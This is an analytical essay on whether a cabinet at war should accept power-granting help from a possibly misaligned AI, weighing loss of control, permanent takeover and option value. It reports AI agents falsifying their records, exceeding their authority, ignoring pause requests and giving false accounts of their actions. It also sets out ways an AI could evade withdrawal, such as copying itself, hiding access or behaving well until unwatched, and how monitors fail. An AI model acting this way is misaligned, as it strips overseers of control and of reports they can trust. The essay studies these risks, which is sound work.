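Watching the agents is getting harder. METR's investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. The public hears only about incidents that someone has detected, so the fact that people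 stopped the agents in every well-known case is less reassuring than it sounds.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Some of OpenAI's agents saw what the others were doing and declined to join in. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, though it made this estimate after learning what to look for. Both organisations had also run their tests with safeguards reduced or switched off. The instructions and software around OpenAI's public products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is less reassuring for the cabinet than for ordinary users, because a government at war may want its AI to break into enemy networks and would then have to remove some of the same safeguards.

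According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI probably lost control of its agents in July and then regained it, so loss of control can sometimes be reversed. But a company that stops a test loses some time and money, while the cabinet might have to switch off the system that was keeping the enemy out of its capital.

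### How withdrawal could become impossible

An AI system could resist or evade the withdrawal of its power. Even without a fear of death, almost any goal gives it some reason to stay on, because it can't finish its task once people have switched it off. Bales describes the same reasoning about money, which helps with so many goals that systems with very different aims might all seek it. An evasive system could copy itself, hide some of its access, or behave well until people stopped watching. It might also leave things behind for others to use. In both July incidents, later agents used accounts or access that earlier agents had left, so ending one agent's run did not end the access it had gained.

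People could become too dependent on an AI to take back its power, even if it didn't resist. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the erosion of control as a separate danger from AI agents that break loose. People would still know how to switch the AI off, and the switch would work, but using it would stop the trains, the hospitals and the army's supplies. Even a system with no hidden aims could become impossible to remove in this way, and a misaligned one could encourage the dependence just by being useful.

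*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how this could happen to a whole society. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human labour and thought to function, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. In the United States, payments for labour equal about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their wages and much of their influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

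Competition would drive the change. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that did not, and the winner could use its profits to lobby for looser rules. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay wealthy for a long time while their share of influence shrank, so the economy would seem to be thriving. In worse versions, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible", and that aligning each system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

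Oil states offer a partial test of the claim that governments neglect people they do not need. Qatar funds most of its public spending from oil and gas, and its citizens live well but have little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a source of revenue that does not depend on taxpayers' work. But Norway still needs its people to run everything else, so its example doesn't tell us what would happen if machines did that work too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A chip shortage or a political backlash could interrupt that progress while workers still had the power to strike.

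The cabinet might go through the same process much faster, because an army that is losing may automate in months what a peacetime economy would automate over decades. Winning the war might not end the dependence, because a country that switched off its AI systems would fall behind any states that kept theirs.

The third possibility is that the AI outmatches every human opponent and so holds the decisive strategic advantage itself. Even if everyone noticed the danger and agreed to withdraw the system's power, the attempt would fail. The AI would need far greater abilities than the agents of 2026 displayed.

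These possibilities can reinforce one another. If dependence makes ministers put off a decision for a year, an evasive system has another year to spread or become stronger.

### Why an AI's rule might not decay

The usual causes of decay in human rule might not affect an AI. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the most abhorrent societies of the past relied on people, which left people with some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs. An AI that could manage without people would not have this weakness. It would not age, so it would need no heir, and destroying one copy would leave the others running. The yearly chance of recovering self-government could then be close to zero, far below the 1.4 percent estimated from past conquests.

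However, an AI ruler would be as vulnerable as a human one until machines could also make its chips and keep its power stations running. The factories in the offer would be a small step towards that.

Copies of a system may not work together smoothly either. OpenAI's agents sometimes blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. A ruler made up of such agents could face mutiny among them. But METR also found that, within days, the agents had divided up their work and developed conventions for claiming tasks, vetoing plans and calling a halt. More capable systems might well coordinate better.

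### Reasons to expect that people could regain control

Ministers could accept the system's help for six months and then cut it off only if it were still weak enough to shut down at that point. Today's systems are weak enough, and the one that approaches the cabinet may be too, but the deal would make it stronger. A system with hidden aims would also have good reason to cooperate until it could no longer be cut off. The cabinet could reduce this danger by setting a date for withdrawal and keeping enough trained people to carry it out, but it would have to keep to that date even if the system was winning the war.

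Several AI systems might check one another. Bales suggests that systems that care about human flourishing could build institutions to restrain those that don't. If two monitoring systems each miss 10 percent of violations, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1 percent. If the same training makes them miss the same violations, both could miss close to 10 percent. Bales adds that whether AI systems would side with one another against people depends partly on what people can offer them and on whether the systems have better ways of cooperating among themselves. The July incidents are concerning here because agents with different tasks cooperated without permission and did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. A useful monitor would need to come from a different developer and have no way to communicate with the system it was checking.

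Misalignment may also be mild. Bales considers the possibility that developers' imperfect control over an AI's goals will still be enough to give it a minimum of respect for people, or that training will leave it unwilling to use harmful means. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. A mildly misaligned system might pad its reports or cut corners but still accept being switched off. The false accounts that the cabinet's engineers caught are compatible with mild misalignment, but they are some evidence against it, since a system that conceals small things may also be hiding something serious. Mild misalignment also does little to prevent dependence, which can develop even when a system's aims are harmless.

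Finally, AI may never improve fast enough to outmatch everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad's 2025 paper "Against the singularity hypothesis" as possibly one of the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis relies on growth assumptions that have too little support. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances, and a shortage of one input can hold back progress that depends on many. Rendall and colleagues also report the view that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

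Slow growth would give people more time to notice problems and test each new system, so it greatly weakens the fear that an AI will suddenly become unbeatable. It does much less to ease concern about dependence on AI, which Kulveit and colleagues expect even from gradual progress. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below the level of superintelligence. A minister who finds Thorstad convincing should therefore worry less about a sudden jump in AI capability, but about as much as before about relying on AI to run supply depots.

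### What is established and what is inferred

AI agents have acted outside their authority, deceived people and regained access after their operators removed it. People have also stopped such agents, often within hours of noticing. But these agents mostly operated in tests, and people could switch them off with tolerable disruption. In no known case have people had to take back an army's weapons or a country's supply network from an AI that resisted.

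The claim that an AI's power could become permanent is an inference that assumes AI will become much more capable, or at least that societies will come to depend on it. The strongest form of the claim also assumes that machines will replace human labour in the physical world. These assumptions are plausible, but past incidents can do little to confirm them. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This is a forecast, though it could be right, since more capable agents may be better at avoiding detection.

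In the opening hypothetical, a misaligned AI had a 50 percent chance of taking power permanently, which is far too high for a system that only gives advice. Suppose that advice alone would raise the country's chance of avoiding defeat from 30 to 45 percent, and that a misaligned adviser would have a 2 percent chance of taking power permanently. With the same 20 percent chance of misalignment, taking only the advice would add a 0.4 percent risk of permanent loss. The full offer lowers the risk of defeat by 5 percentage points for each point of permanent risk it adds, while advice alone lowers it by about 37. If these guesses are even roughly right, the cabinet should ask for the plans without the data centre. If the system refuses, the cabinet should closely examine its reasons for needing the data centre.

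## Comparing the permanent outcomes

If both the neighbour's rule and the AI system's rule could be permanent, the cabinet has to ask which would be worse. It can't decide this from irreversibility, which is about how long an outcome lasts, not how bad it is. Permanent world peace would also be irreversible, and few people would object to it for that reason.

### Four permanent outcomes

| Outcome | People alive today | Later generations |
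|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Everyone dies | No people are born, though AI systems may exist |
| Survival under an indifferent AI | Many may live, without influence | Perhaps a small population, while the AI uses nearly everything else for its own aims |
| Rule by an AI with partly good values | Most probably live, perhaps comfortably | Possibly many good lives that lack something important, such as freedom |
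| Unending human tyranny | Most live, except those the ruler kills | Anything from dull obedience to torture |

Three of these could follow from helping a misaligned AI, and nobody knows which is most likely. A commenter on the post *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50 percent than to 99 percent. The commenter guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so an AI that cared about people even slightly could spare them and lose very little. But an AI that built factories and power stations as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people by accident.

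Human extinction caused by AI would also differ from extinction in a nuclear war, because the AI systems would survive. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share many human moral concepts. He would be as happy to give them some control of the future as to give it to human children who don't share his exact values. If he is right, a world without people could still contain a great deal of good. This depends on the AI systems being conscious and having good lives, and nobody can yet reliably check either.

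### Davidson's argument

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) questions most people's assumption that a human dictator of the world would be better than a machine. Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, calls it a rough research note and says he is less confident than usual in its conclusions.

He starts by comparing ordinary people, who fall far short of their own moral standards, with current AI models, which he considers more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He thinks people behave worse because selfishness and cruelty often helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and selfish behaviour still benefits people in many small ways over a lifetime. Developers, by contrast, try to reward a model only for good behaviour, and they can watch its actions, and to some extent its reasoning, far more closely than any society watches its members.

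The comparison should be between the kind of person who would seize power and the kind of AI that would, because the average person will never rule the world and the average AI may not either. Davidson suspects that the person would be self-obsessed and would probably have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Such a person might also be vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals would not specifically aim to hurt anyone, and its developers would try not to train cruelty into it.

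Davidson offers one reason for hope about the human ruler. People with these traits often treat others badly because they gain something by it, and someone who already ruled the world and had technology that produced everything in abundance would have less to gain. This may be too hopeful about people who enjoy domination for its own sake, since abundance wouldn't remove that motive.

Davidson also thinks competence matters a great deal. An AI able to take over would have to be extremely smart, so it would be less likely than a person to make a catastrophic mistake, for instance in handling threats. He acknowledges that a human ruler could avoid such mistakes with good advice from AI systems, but only if they followed it.

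### What a takeover reveals about the AI

The main argument against this is that an AI takeover would itself be evidence that the attempt to align the AI had failed. Davidson illustrates the point with a graph of two distributions, one for how good a person's values might be and one for an AI's. The AI distribution has a higher average but is much wider, because people know much less about what future AI systems will want than about what other people want. A line towards the bad end marks how bad someone's values would have to be for them to seize power.

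His graph has no numbers, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose people's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AI systems' scores follow one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and any person or AI that scores below −2 would seize power given the chance. About 2 percent of people and 16 percent of AI systems would then score below −2. Those people would average about −2.4, and those AI systems about −3.6. So AI systems could be better than people on average, while the AI systems that take over are worse than the people who do.

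Davidson then says that the line is not quite right, because whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate goals than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom and property. An AI with generous goals might take over to achieve them. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept human correction, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

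An AI that takes over might still have good values, but the chance of this depends on how much more likely AIs with bad values are to take over. Suppose developers have a 70 percent chance of giving an AI good values. If an AI with bad values is twice as likely to take over as one with good values, the chance that an AI that has taken over has good values is about 54 percent. If it is ten times as likely, the chance falls to about 19 percent.

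The cabinet has also caught its system giving false accounts of its actions, so at least some of the training in honesty has failed. Davidson expects future systems to learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting things done, with much less training in how to treat people. He names logistics, engineering and manufacturing as fields where AI might get little such training, and a system that plans campaigns and designs weapons seems to do very similar work. He thinks such systems might waste large parts of the future, though he would still expect them to create a lot of value.

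Davidson was "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad". After considering the same arguments, one reader on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, thought human takeover would probably be better, but with significant uncertainty.

### Replies on LessWrong

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, replied to Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum. He argued that Davidson is right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it turns out to be hard, because the difficulty affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values would be if it did. Hubinger thought Davidson's view would hold if developers kept to the training methods that had produced the friendly chatbots of the time. But he expected them to move towards rewarding systems for results, as OpenAI had done with its reasoning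 model o1, and thought this would make alignment much harder.

Events since then somewhat support Hubinger's view. The Hugging Face attackers seemed interested in how their test was scored, which is the sort of aim one would expect from training that rewards results. But their behaviour shows little about what such systems would do if they controlled the whole world.

Another commenter disputed Davidson's claim that AI systems would care about things people can recognise, arguing that systems trained by reward often pick up goals their trainers never intended, such as spotting the rulers in medical photographs instead of the tumours. Someone else pointed out that this shows only that an AI may not want what its trainers want, since a ruler is a human concept. The first commenter conceded the point but still expected the goals of more complex systems to become harder to recognise, while admitting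 to having no strong evidence.

The most damaging reply was that Davidson's evidence of kindness comes from settings in which an AI with hidden aims would also behave well. Defenders answered that an AI that is kind in every situation anyone can devise is kind. But no tester can put an AI in real control of the world, which is the one situation where its kindness would have to hold.

Several people also argued that an AI is much more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction. Nearly everything people want beyond food and shelter, such as being loved, admired or feared, involves other people, so even a monstrous ruler would keep some of them alive. A sceptic replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. Without that need, Hitler might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity, and a lonely dictator might come to prefer AI companions. The first commenter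 said that survivors would at least have some chance of a better world later. Russell made the same argument long ago, but it holds only if the tyranny can end.

### Seizing the world and losing a war

Davidson compares an AI with one person, or a small group, who uses AI to take over the world, but the cabinet faces a neighbouring state that wants its territory. Much of his case against human rulers is that such takeovers select for unusually ruthless people, and that selection may be weaker here. The neighbour's leaders may have inherited the war or come to power through an election, and their officials, courts and generals may restrain them. They also have a country of their own to run, and may want nothing from the rest of the world.

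The difference shrinks if the neighbour's AI frees its leaders from those restraints, since a few people could end up controlling a state that no longer needs its officials. Starting a war of conquest is also some evidence of bad character. The cabinet can therefore apply Davidson's argument to a war that ends with one ruthless person in permanent control of everything, but it is little help in judging an ordinary defeat, even a long one.

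### McMahan on future generations

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), the philosopher Jefferson McMahan thought the choice between "red" and "dead" was usually framed too narrowly. Someone who says they would rather die than live under Soviet rule is expressing their own preference. Even a judgment about what would be best for their whole country leaves out the enemy's citizens, people in neutral states and future generations. McMahan wrote that for many people in poorer countries, Soviet domination might be no worse than the life they already had. He asked whether it was better to be a dissident in communist Poland or in Iran under the Shah.

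McMahan gave most of his attention to the unborn. He used an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer the claim that concern for them is a reason to risk nuclear war. That claim assumes that people born under Soviet rule would suffer from it, while people who are never born lose nothing. On Parfit's argument, a Soviet victory would change whom people met and when they had children, so eventually everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If their lives were worth living, they could not complain that Soviet rule had made them worse off.

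Any reason to spare future people Soviet rule must therefore be impersonal, meaning that it concerns how good the world is and not what happens to particular people. McMahan argued that, in impersonal terms, it matters more that future people exist, if their lives would be worth living, than that they live free of Soviet rule. He added that this was "especially" so because nobody could expect Soviet domination to last forever, which suggests he thought the argument held even without that assumption. On his view, even a permanent tyranny would be better than extinction if people's lives under it were worth living.

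McMahan needed to show that there is any moral reason to create happy people. He began with the less controversial claim that it is wrong, other things being equal, to create someone whose life will be too miserable to be worth living. He thought the best explanation is that doing so harms that person. If so, creating someone with a good life must benefit that person, and people have some reason to benefit others.

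McMahan argues that an act can be wrong without being bad for anyone, and he compares two policies to show this. One gives people alive today a small benefit but leaves later generations much poorer, though still with lives worth living. The other keeps the quality of life high indefinitely. The first policy seems clearly wrong, yet it makes nobody worse off, because it also changes who is born. McMahan gave this example in reply to the common objection that an act can't be wrong unless it is bad for somebody, which excludes people who never exist.

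The number of people who miss out on life cannot fully explain why extinction is bad. McMahan noted that if humanity could double its numbers by settling another planet, failing to do so would deny life to as many people as extinction on Earth would, yet almost nobody thinks that failure would be as bad. He suggested that extinction is worse because it also ends the development of human culture and takes much of the meaning out of the last generation's lives. AI systems trained on human writing might carry on some of that culture, so the cultural part of his argument applies less strongly to an AI takeover than to nuclear war.

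### How much future people count

McMahan's conclusion depends on giving possible future people some weight, which not everyone does.

| How future people count | Permanent human tyranny compared with extinction | What matters most about an AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | Better if most later lives are worth living, worse if most are not | What the AI does with the resources of the whole future |
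| Less than living people | Usually the same ranking, but deaths now matter more | Both its treatment of people now and its use of the future |
| Not at all | Better for most living people, unless their lives become worse than death | Whether it kills or mistreats people alive today |
| Only if they suffer | Worse if enough later lives are miserable | How much suffering it creates |

Survival under an indifferent AI changes rank the most depending on whose lives are counted. Someone who counts only living people will rank it far above extinction, because billions of people survive. Someone who counts all possible future people may see the two as almost equally bad, because in both cases the AI uses nearly all the resources that could have supported good lives. If Barnett is right about AI consciousness, someone who gives AI systems full moral weight may rank either outcome well above a poor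 and stagnant human tyranny.

Considering only people alive today also removes most of the reason to worry about permanence. They will probably all be dead in 120 years, so a minister who cares only about them would consider a thousand-year tyranny no worse than one lasting 120 years. That minister could still refuse the AI's help because it might kill people now, but would have little reason to care that its power could never be taken back.

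Few people hold any of these views in a pure form. Many parents care a great deal about their grandchildren's freedom but do not believe they have a duty to have as many grandchildren as possible. McMahan himself held that quality of life matters more than numbers, and that once life gets bad enough, no increase in numbers can make up for a further decline. A minister with similar views could consider permanent tyranny far worse than a free future and still prefer tyranny to extinction.

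### Outcomes worse than extinction

Hook's claim that some lives are not worth living is more troubling when those lives could stay bad forever. If a ruler tortured people for pleasure or revenge, and machines continued the torture after the ruler's death, the result would be far worse than an empty planet. McMahan's principle against creating miserable people would then be a reason to prefer extinction.

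Davidson thinks human rulers are more likely than AI systems to make people suffer, and this is the best part of his argument. Suffering doesn't help with most goals, so an AI with strange aims would usually have no reason to cause it. Humans have had many reasons, including religious zeal, revenge and a desire to keep others subordinate. A ruler who sincerely believed that heretics deserve endless punishment could do as much harm as a sadist.

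An AI could still cause enormous suffering without wanting to. People keep billions of farm animals in bad conditions because it makes meat cheaper, though few people wish the animals harm. An AI might treat people, or other conscious AI systems, the same way. An AI with partly good values also poses a danger that an indifferent one does not. If it wanted people to exist but was badly mistaken about what was good for them, it might keep them alive in conditions they would be desperate to escape. One LessWrong commenter imagined an AI that locked everyone up safely and drugged them into permanent bliss, but did not think this very realistic.

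These outcomes are probably unlikely under either kind of ruler, but they can be so much worse than the others that a small difference in their probability matters more than a large difference in the risk of extinction. Nobody has a good way to estimate such small probabilities. The cabinet should at least avoid assuming that extinction is the worst possible outcome and that any human ruler is therefore the safer choice.

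### Judging a particular rival

A human rival is always a particular enemy, and people's opinion of that enemy can decide how they compare its victory with the empowerment of a misaligned AI. Many Americans start from the belief that a Chinese victory in the AI competition with the United States would be a disaster. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". The essay *China Derangement Syndrome* collects similar statements by other prominent people, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, and criticises the attitude behind them.

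Andreessen made his claim in an essay against AI safety regulation. To believe it, one has to think that Chinese dominance is a greater danger than losing control of AI, considering both probability and harm. Someone could reach that view by thinking that loss of control is very unlikely, or that Chinese rule would be nearly as bad as extinction. Evidence against one of these beliefs does not weaken the other.

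*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, judges a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) mainly by people's welfare. On that basis, it finds some common reasons for disliking the party less decisive in the long term than they seem. It adds that such a future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy, diversity or human rights for their own sake. Two people could therefore agree on everything the party would do and still disagree about how bad its victory would be.

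A rival's character also affects the chance that its AI escapes control. A party determined to keep its monopoly on power has a selfish reason to fear any AI that might take that power away, so it may be quicker than a private company to stop a dangerous project. But officials who fear their superiors may hide the first signs of trouble, as Soviet officials did after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. The party's determination to keep power could also lead it to use AI to enforce loyalty among its own members, which would help make its rule permanent. A rival that was good at controlling AI might therefore make AI takeover less likely but permanent tyranny more likely.

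Current leaders are also a poor guide to a very long future. A cruel government may have milder successors, and a democracy may elect someone who uses AI to stay in office permanently. People who trust their own side more may be comparing their rival's worst leaders with their own best ones.

After three years of war, the cabinet is likely to think the worst of its neighbour. A minister who says that the neighbour's permanent rule would be worse than extinction is claiming that most people's lives under it would not be worth living. Life in the occupied districts offers some evidence. If people there are still marrying, having children and planting crops for next year, the minister is probably wrong about how they have seen their lives so far.

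## Calculating how much irreversibility should count

Irreversibility can properly affect the cabinet's choice in two ways. A permanent loss lasts longer than a temporary one, and it prevents people from acting on what they learn later. The cabinet can roughly estimate both effects.

### A permanent loss lasts longer

If losing self-government does the same harm every year, a loss that lasts a thousand years does twenty times as much harm as one that lasts fifty. Permanence adds no harm beyond that of the extra years. A tyranny that ends after ten thousand years is recoverable, but it is nearly as bad as one that never ends.

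How much the extra years matter depends on whether the cabinet discounts the future. Economists often do, counting a loss as a few percent smaller for each year it is delayed. At 3 percent a year, a permanent loss is only about 30 percent worse than a fifty-year one, because losses centuries away count for almost nothing. Discounting makes sense for money, which people can invest in the meantime. Many philosophers reject it for wellbeing, since a prisoner in 2300 will suffer as much as a prisoner today. Two ministers who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about how much permanence matters because one discounts and the other doesn't.

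### Keeping a choice open

The second way uses option value, the value of keeping a choice open. Economists worked out the theory in the 1970s while studying natural areas that developers could permanently destroy. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that someone who expects to learn more has an extra reason to delay an irreversible step.

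Suppose a planner can clear a forest for farmland this year, or keep it standing and decide next year. Clearing it is irreversible. This year the farm would earn 10 more than the forest. From next year on, the farm would be worth 60. The forest would be worth 100 if its plants turn out to contain a useful drug and nothing if they don't. The odds are even, and researchers will know the answer by next year. The planner has three plans to choose from.

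- Clear the forest now. This is worth 10 + 60 = 70.
- Keep the forest this year, but settle next year's decision now. The forest's average value next year is 50, so the planner would decide to clear it then, which is worth 60.
- Keep the forest this year and decide after the research. Half the time the planner keeps a forest worth 100, and half the time clears it for a farm worth 60, so the average is 80.

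A planner who forgets about the research values keeping the forest at 60 and clearing it at 70, and so clears it. If the planner expects to use the research, the value of keeping the forest rises to 80, which is enough to justify keeping it. The option value is 80 − 60 = 20, the gain from deciding later with the new knowledge instead of fixing the later decision in advance.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If *F* and *C* are the uncertain later values of the forest and the cleared land, and E means the average over all the possibilities, then

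option value = E[max(*F*, *C*)] − max(E[*F*], E[*C*]).

This is never negative, because whatever the research finds, the planner who waited can choose a use of the land at least as good as the one fixed in advance. Waiting is therefore at least as good on average too. The result doesn't depend on disliking risk, since the planner in the example cares only about averages. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages, which is the same mistake made by the planner who clears the forest.

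*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes option value from the overall benefit of learning. In the forest example, the option value is 20, but the research makes the planner only 10 better off, because without it the planner would have cleared the forest at once and got 70.

People seem to behave roughly as they should under the theory. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) varied how much information subjects could expect before a later decision. The results strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more take a less irreversible position today. However, the subjects were making investment choices in a laboratory and did not face a military threat.

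### When waiting is worth nothing

Fisher explains that waiting has value only because the decision maker will learn something while they can still choose. A cabinet that waits for a test benefits only if the result arrives before the capital falls and could change its decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

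Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original theory also assumed that knowledge arrives with time whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step. That was reasonable for the forest, since botanists can study the plants while the trees are still standing, but it is less reasonable for AI. The cabinet can learn a lot about the system by reading its plans and inspecting its software, but it may only be able to learn how the system behaves with real power by giving it some.

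Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, found that the usual reason for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information. In his example of genetically modified organisms, a small release might teach regulators something they could never learn by waiting and help them decide on a larger one. The cabinet might likewise learn something by letting the system run one factory. But the knowledge comes too late if the first step already lets the system take over, and handing over the data centre to find out whether the system is trustworthy would do that.

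Estimates of option value in real decisions vary a lot. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than how much the forest was worth. In a survey of 158 people about improving water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, people's answers implied that they would want compensation for giving up the chance to learn more, equal to over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement.

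### When learning favours less caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that people who expect to learn more should be more careful now for some decisions but not for others. He called one source of information better than another if everyone who might use them would do at least as well with the first as with the second.

For an all-or-nothing irreversible choice, better information always favours holding back. It raises the value of holding back without changing the value of committing now, because only someone who hasn't yet committed can use it.

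Many choices are matters of degree, however, and for these the answer varies. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to turn into highway, and the more the planner expects to learn, the less land the planner paves at first. With saving, the effect can go either way. Spending money is mildly irreversible, since it leaves less for later. Someone who expects to learn which investments will do well has a reason to save more, because each dollar saved will do more good. But the same person also has less need to worry about the future, which is a reason to spend more now.

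Which reason is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, which in this model is the percentage by which the benefit of an extra dollar falls when a person's spending rises by 1 percent. Better information increases saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, reduces it if above 1, and leaves it unchanged if exactly 1. Epstein found that the effect of better information is similarly ambiguous for a firm that has to order machines before it knows the price its product will sell for.

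A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, concludes that the case for caution holds more widely than economists generally recognise. But it confirms that the case fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which in Epstein's savings model is the same as having high relative risk aversion.

When the cabinet must take or leave the AI's full offer, the prospect of a good test clearly favours holding back. Handing over factories one by one resembles paving farmland, and the prospect of a test probably favours handing over fewer. But the army's fuel may be more like savings. If intelligence officers expect to learn within a month where the neighbour will attack, each litre saved will do more good, but the army will also need fewer litres to hold the line. The general staff could therefore reasonably burn more fuel now because it expects this information.

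### When both choices are irreversible

The legal scholar Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned option theory into a rule for regulators. He argued that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should be willing to pay now for an "option" to prevent it later.

This rule is easy to apply when only one choice is irreversible, but harder when both are, as in climate policy. According to the OECD chapter, a government that delays cutting emissions risks irreversible warming, while one that acts early spends money it can't get back. The planner has to compare the options that each choice would close off.

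The cabinet is in the same position. If it refuses the AI's help, it can still accept later, but only while it has a data centre to offer, which is six months at most. If the neighbour's victory would be permanent, the cabinet also loses every later option for its people once the capital falls. If it accepts and the AI is misaligned, people in every country lose those options. A minister who applies Sunstein's rule only to the AI will refuse its help, although the same rule applied only to the neighbour favours accepting it.

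Sunstein (2010) noted in a later paper, *Irreversibility*, that because time passes, any loss is in a sense irreversible. Nobody can give back a year spent under occupation, for example. The cabinet therefore has to ask how much would be lost, for how long, and what people could still do about it, since asking which outcomes are irreversible can't settle much.

### How much risk of misalignment to accept

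Suppose a minister gives victory a score of 100, a defeat that people later undo 70, permanent defeat 10 and AI takeover 0. The score of 70 allows for the deaths and the years of occupation. The minister might rank takeover below permanent defeat by a human rival for reasons such as the risk of extinction and the harm to other countries, but some people would reverse that order.

Suppose also that the country would have a 20 percent chance of winning without the AI and an 80 percent chance with the help of a trustworthy AI, and that a misaligned AI would certainly take over. These assumptions are simpler than those in the opening hypothetical, and all the numbers are made up for illustration.

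If the country has an 80 percent chance of recovering from defeat, the average value of defeat is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58. Refusing is then worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 58 = 66.4. Accepting help from a trustworthy AI is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 58 = 91.6. The second column shows the same calculation for a neighbour whose own AI has cut the chance of recovery to 10 percent.

| | 80% chance of recovery | 10% chance of recovery |
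|---|---|---|
| Average value of defeat | 58 | 16 |
| Value of refusing | 66.4 | 32.8 |
| Value of accepting if the AI is trustworthy | 91.6 | 83.2 |
| Highest acceptable probability of misalignment | 28% | 61% |

The last row comes from finding the probability of misalignment, *m*, at which the two choices are equally good. Let *A* be the value of accepting if the AI is trustworthy, *R* the value of refusing and *T* the value of AI takeover. Then

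(1 − *m*) × *A* + *m* × *T* = *R*, so *m* = (*A* − *R*) / (*A* − *T*).

With an 80 percent chance of recovery, this gives 25.2 / 91.6, or about 28 percent. If the system is more likely than that to be misaligned, the cabinet should refuse. With a 10 percent chance of recovery, the limit rises to about 61 percent, so the cabinet should accept help even from a system that is somewhat more likely than not to be misaligned. Refusing would then carry a 72 percent chance of permanent defeat, while accepting at the limit would carry about a 68 percent chance of permanent loss, through takeover or defeat.

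The limits move a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the original case | Limit with 80% chance of recovery | Limit with 10% chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 61% |
| A defeat later undone is worth 99 | 12% | 58% |
| AI takeover is worth 20 | 35% | 80% |
| A trustworthy AI raises the chance of victory only to 50% | 16% | 43% |
| If refused, a misaligned AI has an even chance of taking over with another partner's help | 43% | 75% |
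| A misaligned AI has only an even chance of taking over, and otherwise helps fully | 55% | No limit |

Someone who takes a very long view might value a defeat later undone at 99, since fifty years of occupation are only 1 percent of a 5,000-year future. That lowers the limit from 28 to about 12 percent when recovery is likely, because the AI would mostly be protecting the country from something that hardly matters on that scale. It makes little difference when recovery is unlikely, since few defeats would be undone. This is probably the strongest version of the case for refusing, but it gives very little weight to the people who would live and die under the occupation.

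A minister who thinks survival under an AI might be tolerable could value takeover at 20 instead of 0, which is higher than the value of permanent defeat. The limit then rises to about 35 percent if recovery from defeat is likely and about 80 percent if it isn't.

In the last row, the AI might be misaligned but too weak to take over. If recovery from defeat is unlikely, the cabinet should then accept help even from a system it knows to be misaligned, because accepting is worth 41.6 and refusing only 32.8. The row is based on the optimistic assumption that a misaligned system that fails to take over still gives excellent help, when it could instead sabotage the campaign.

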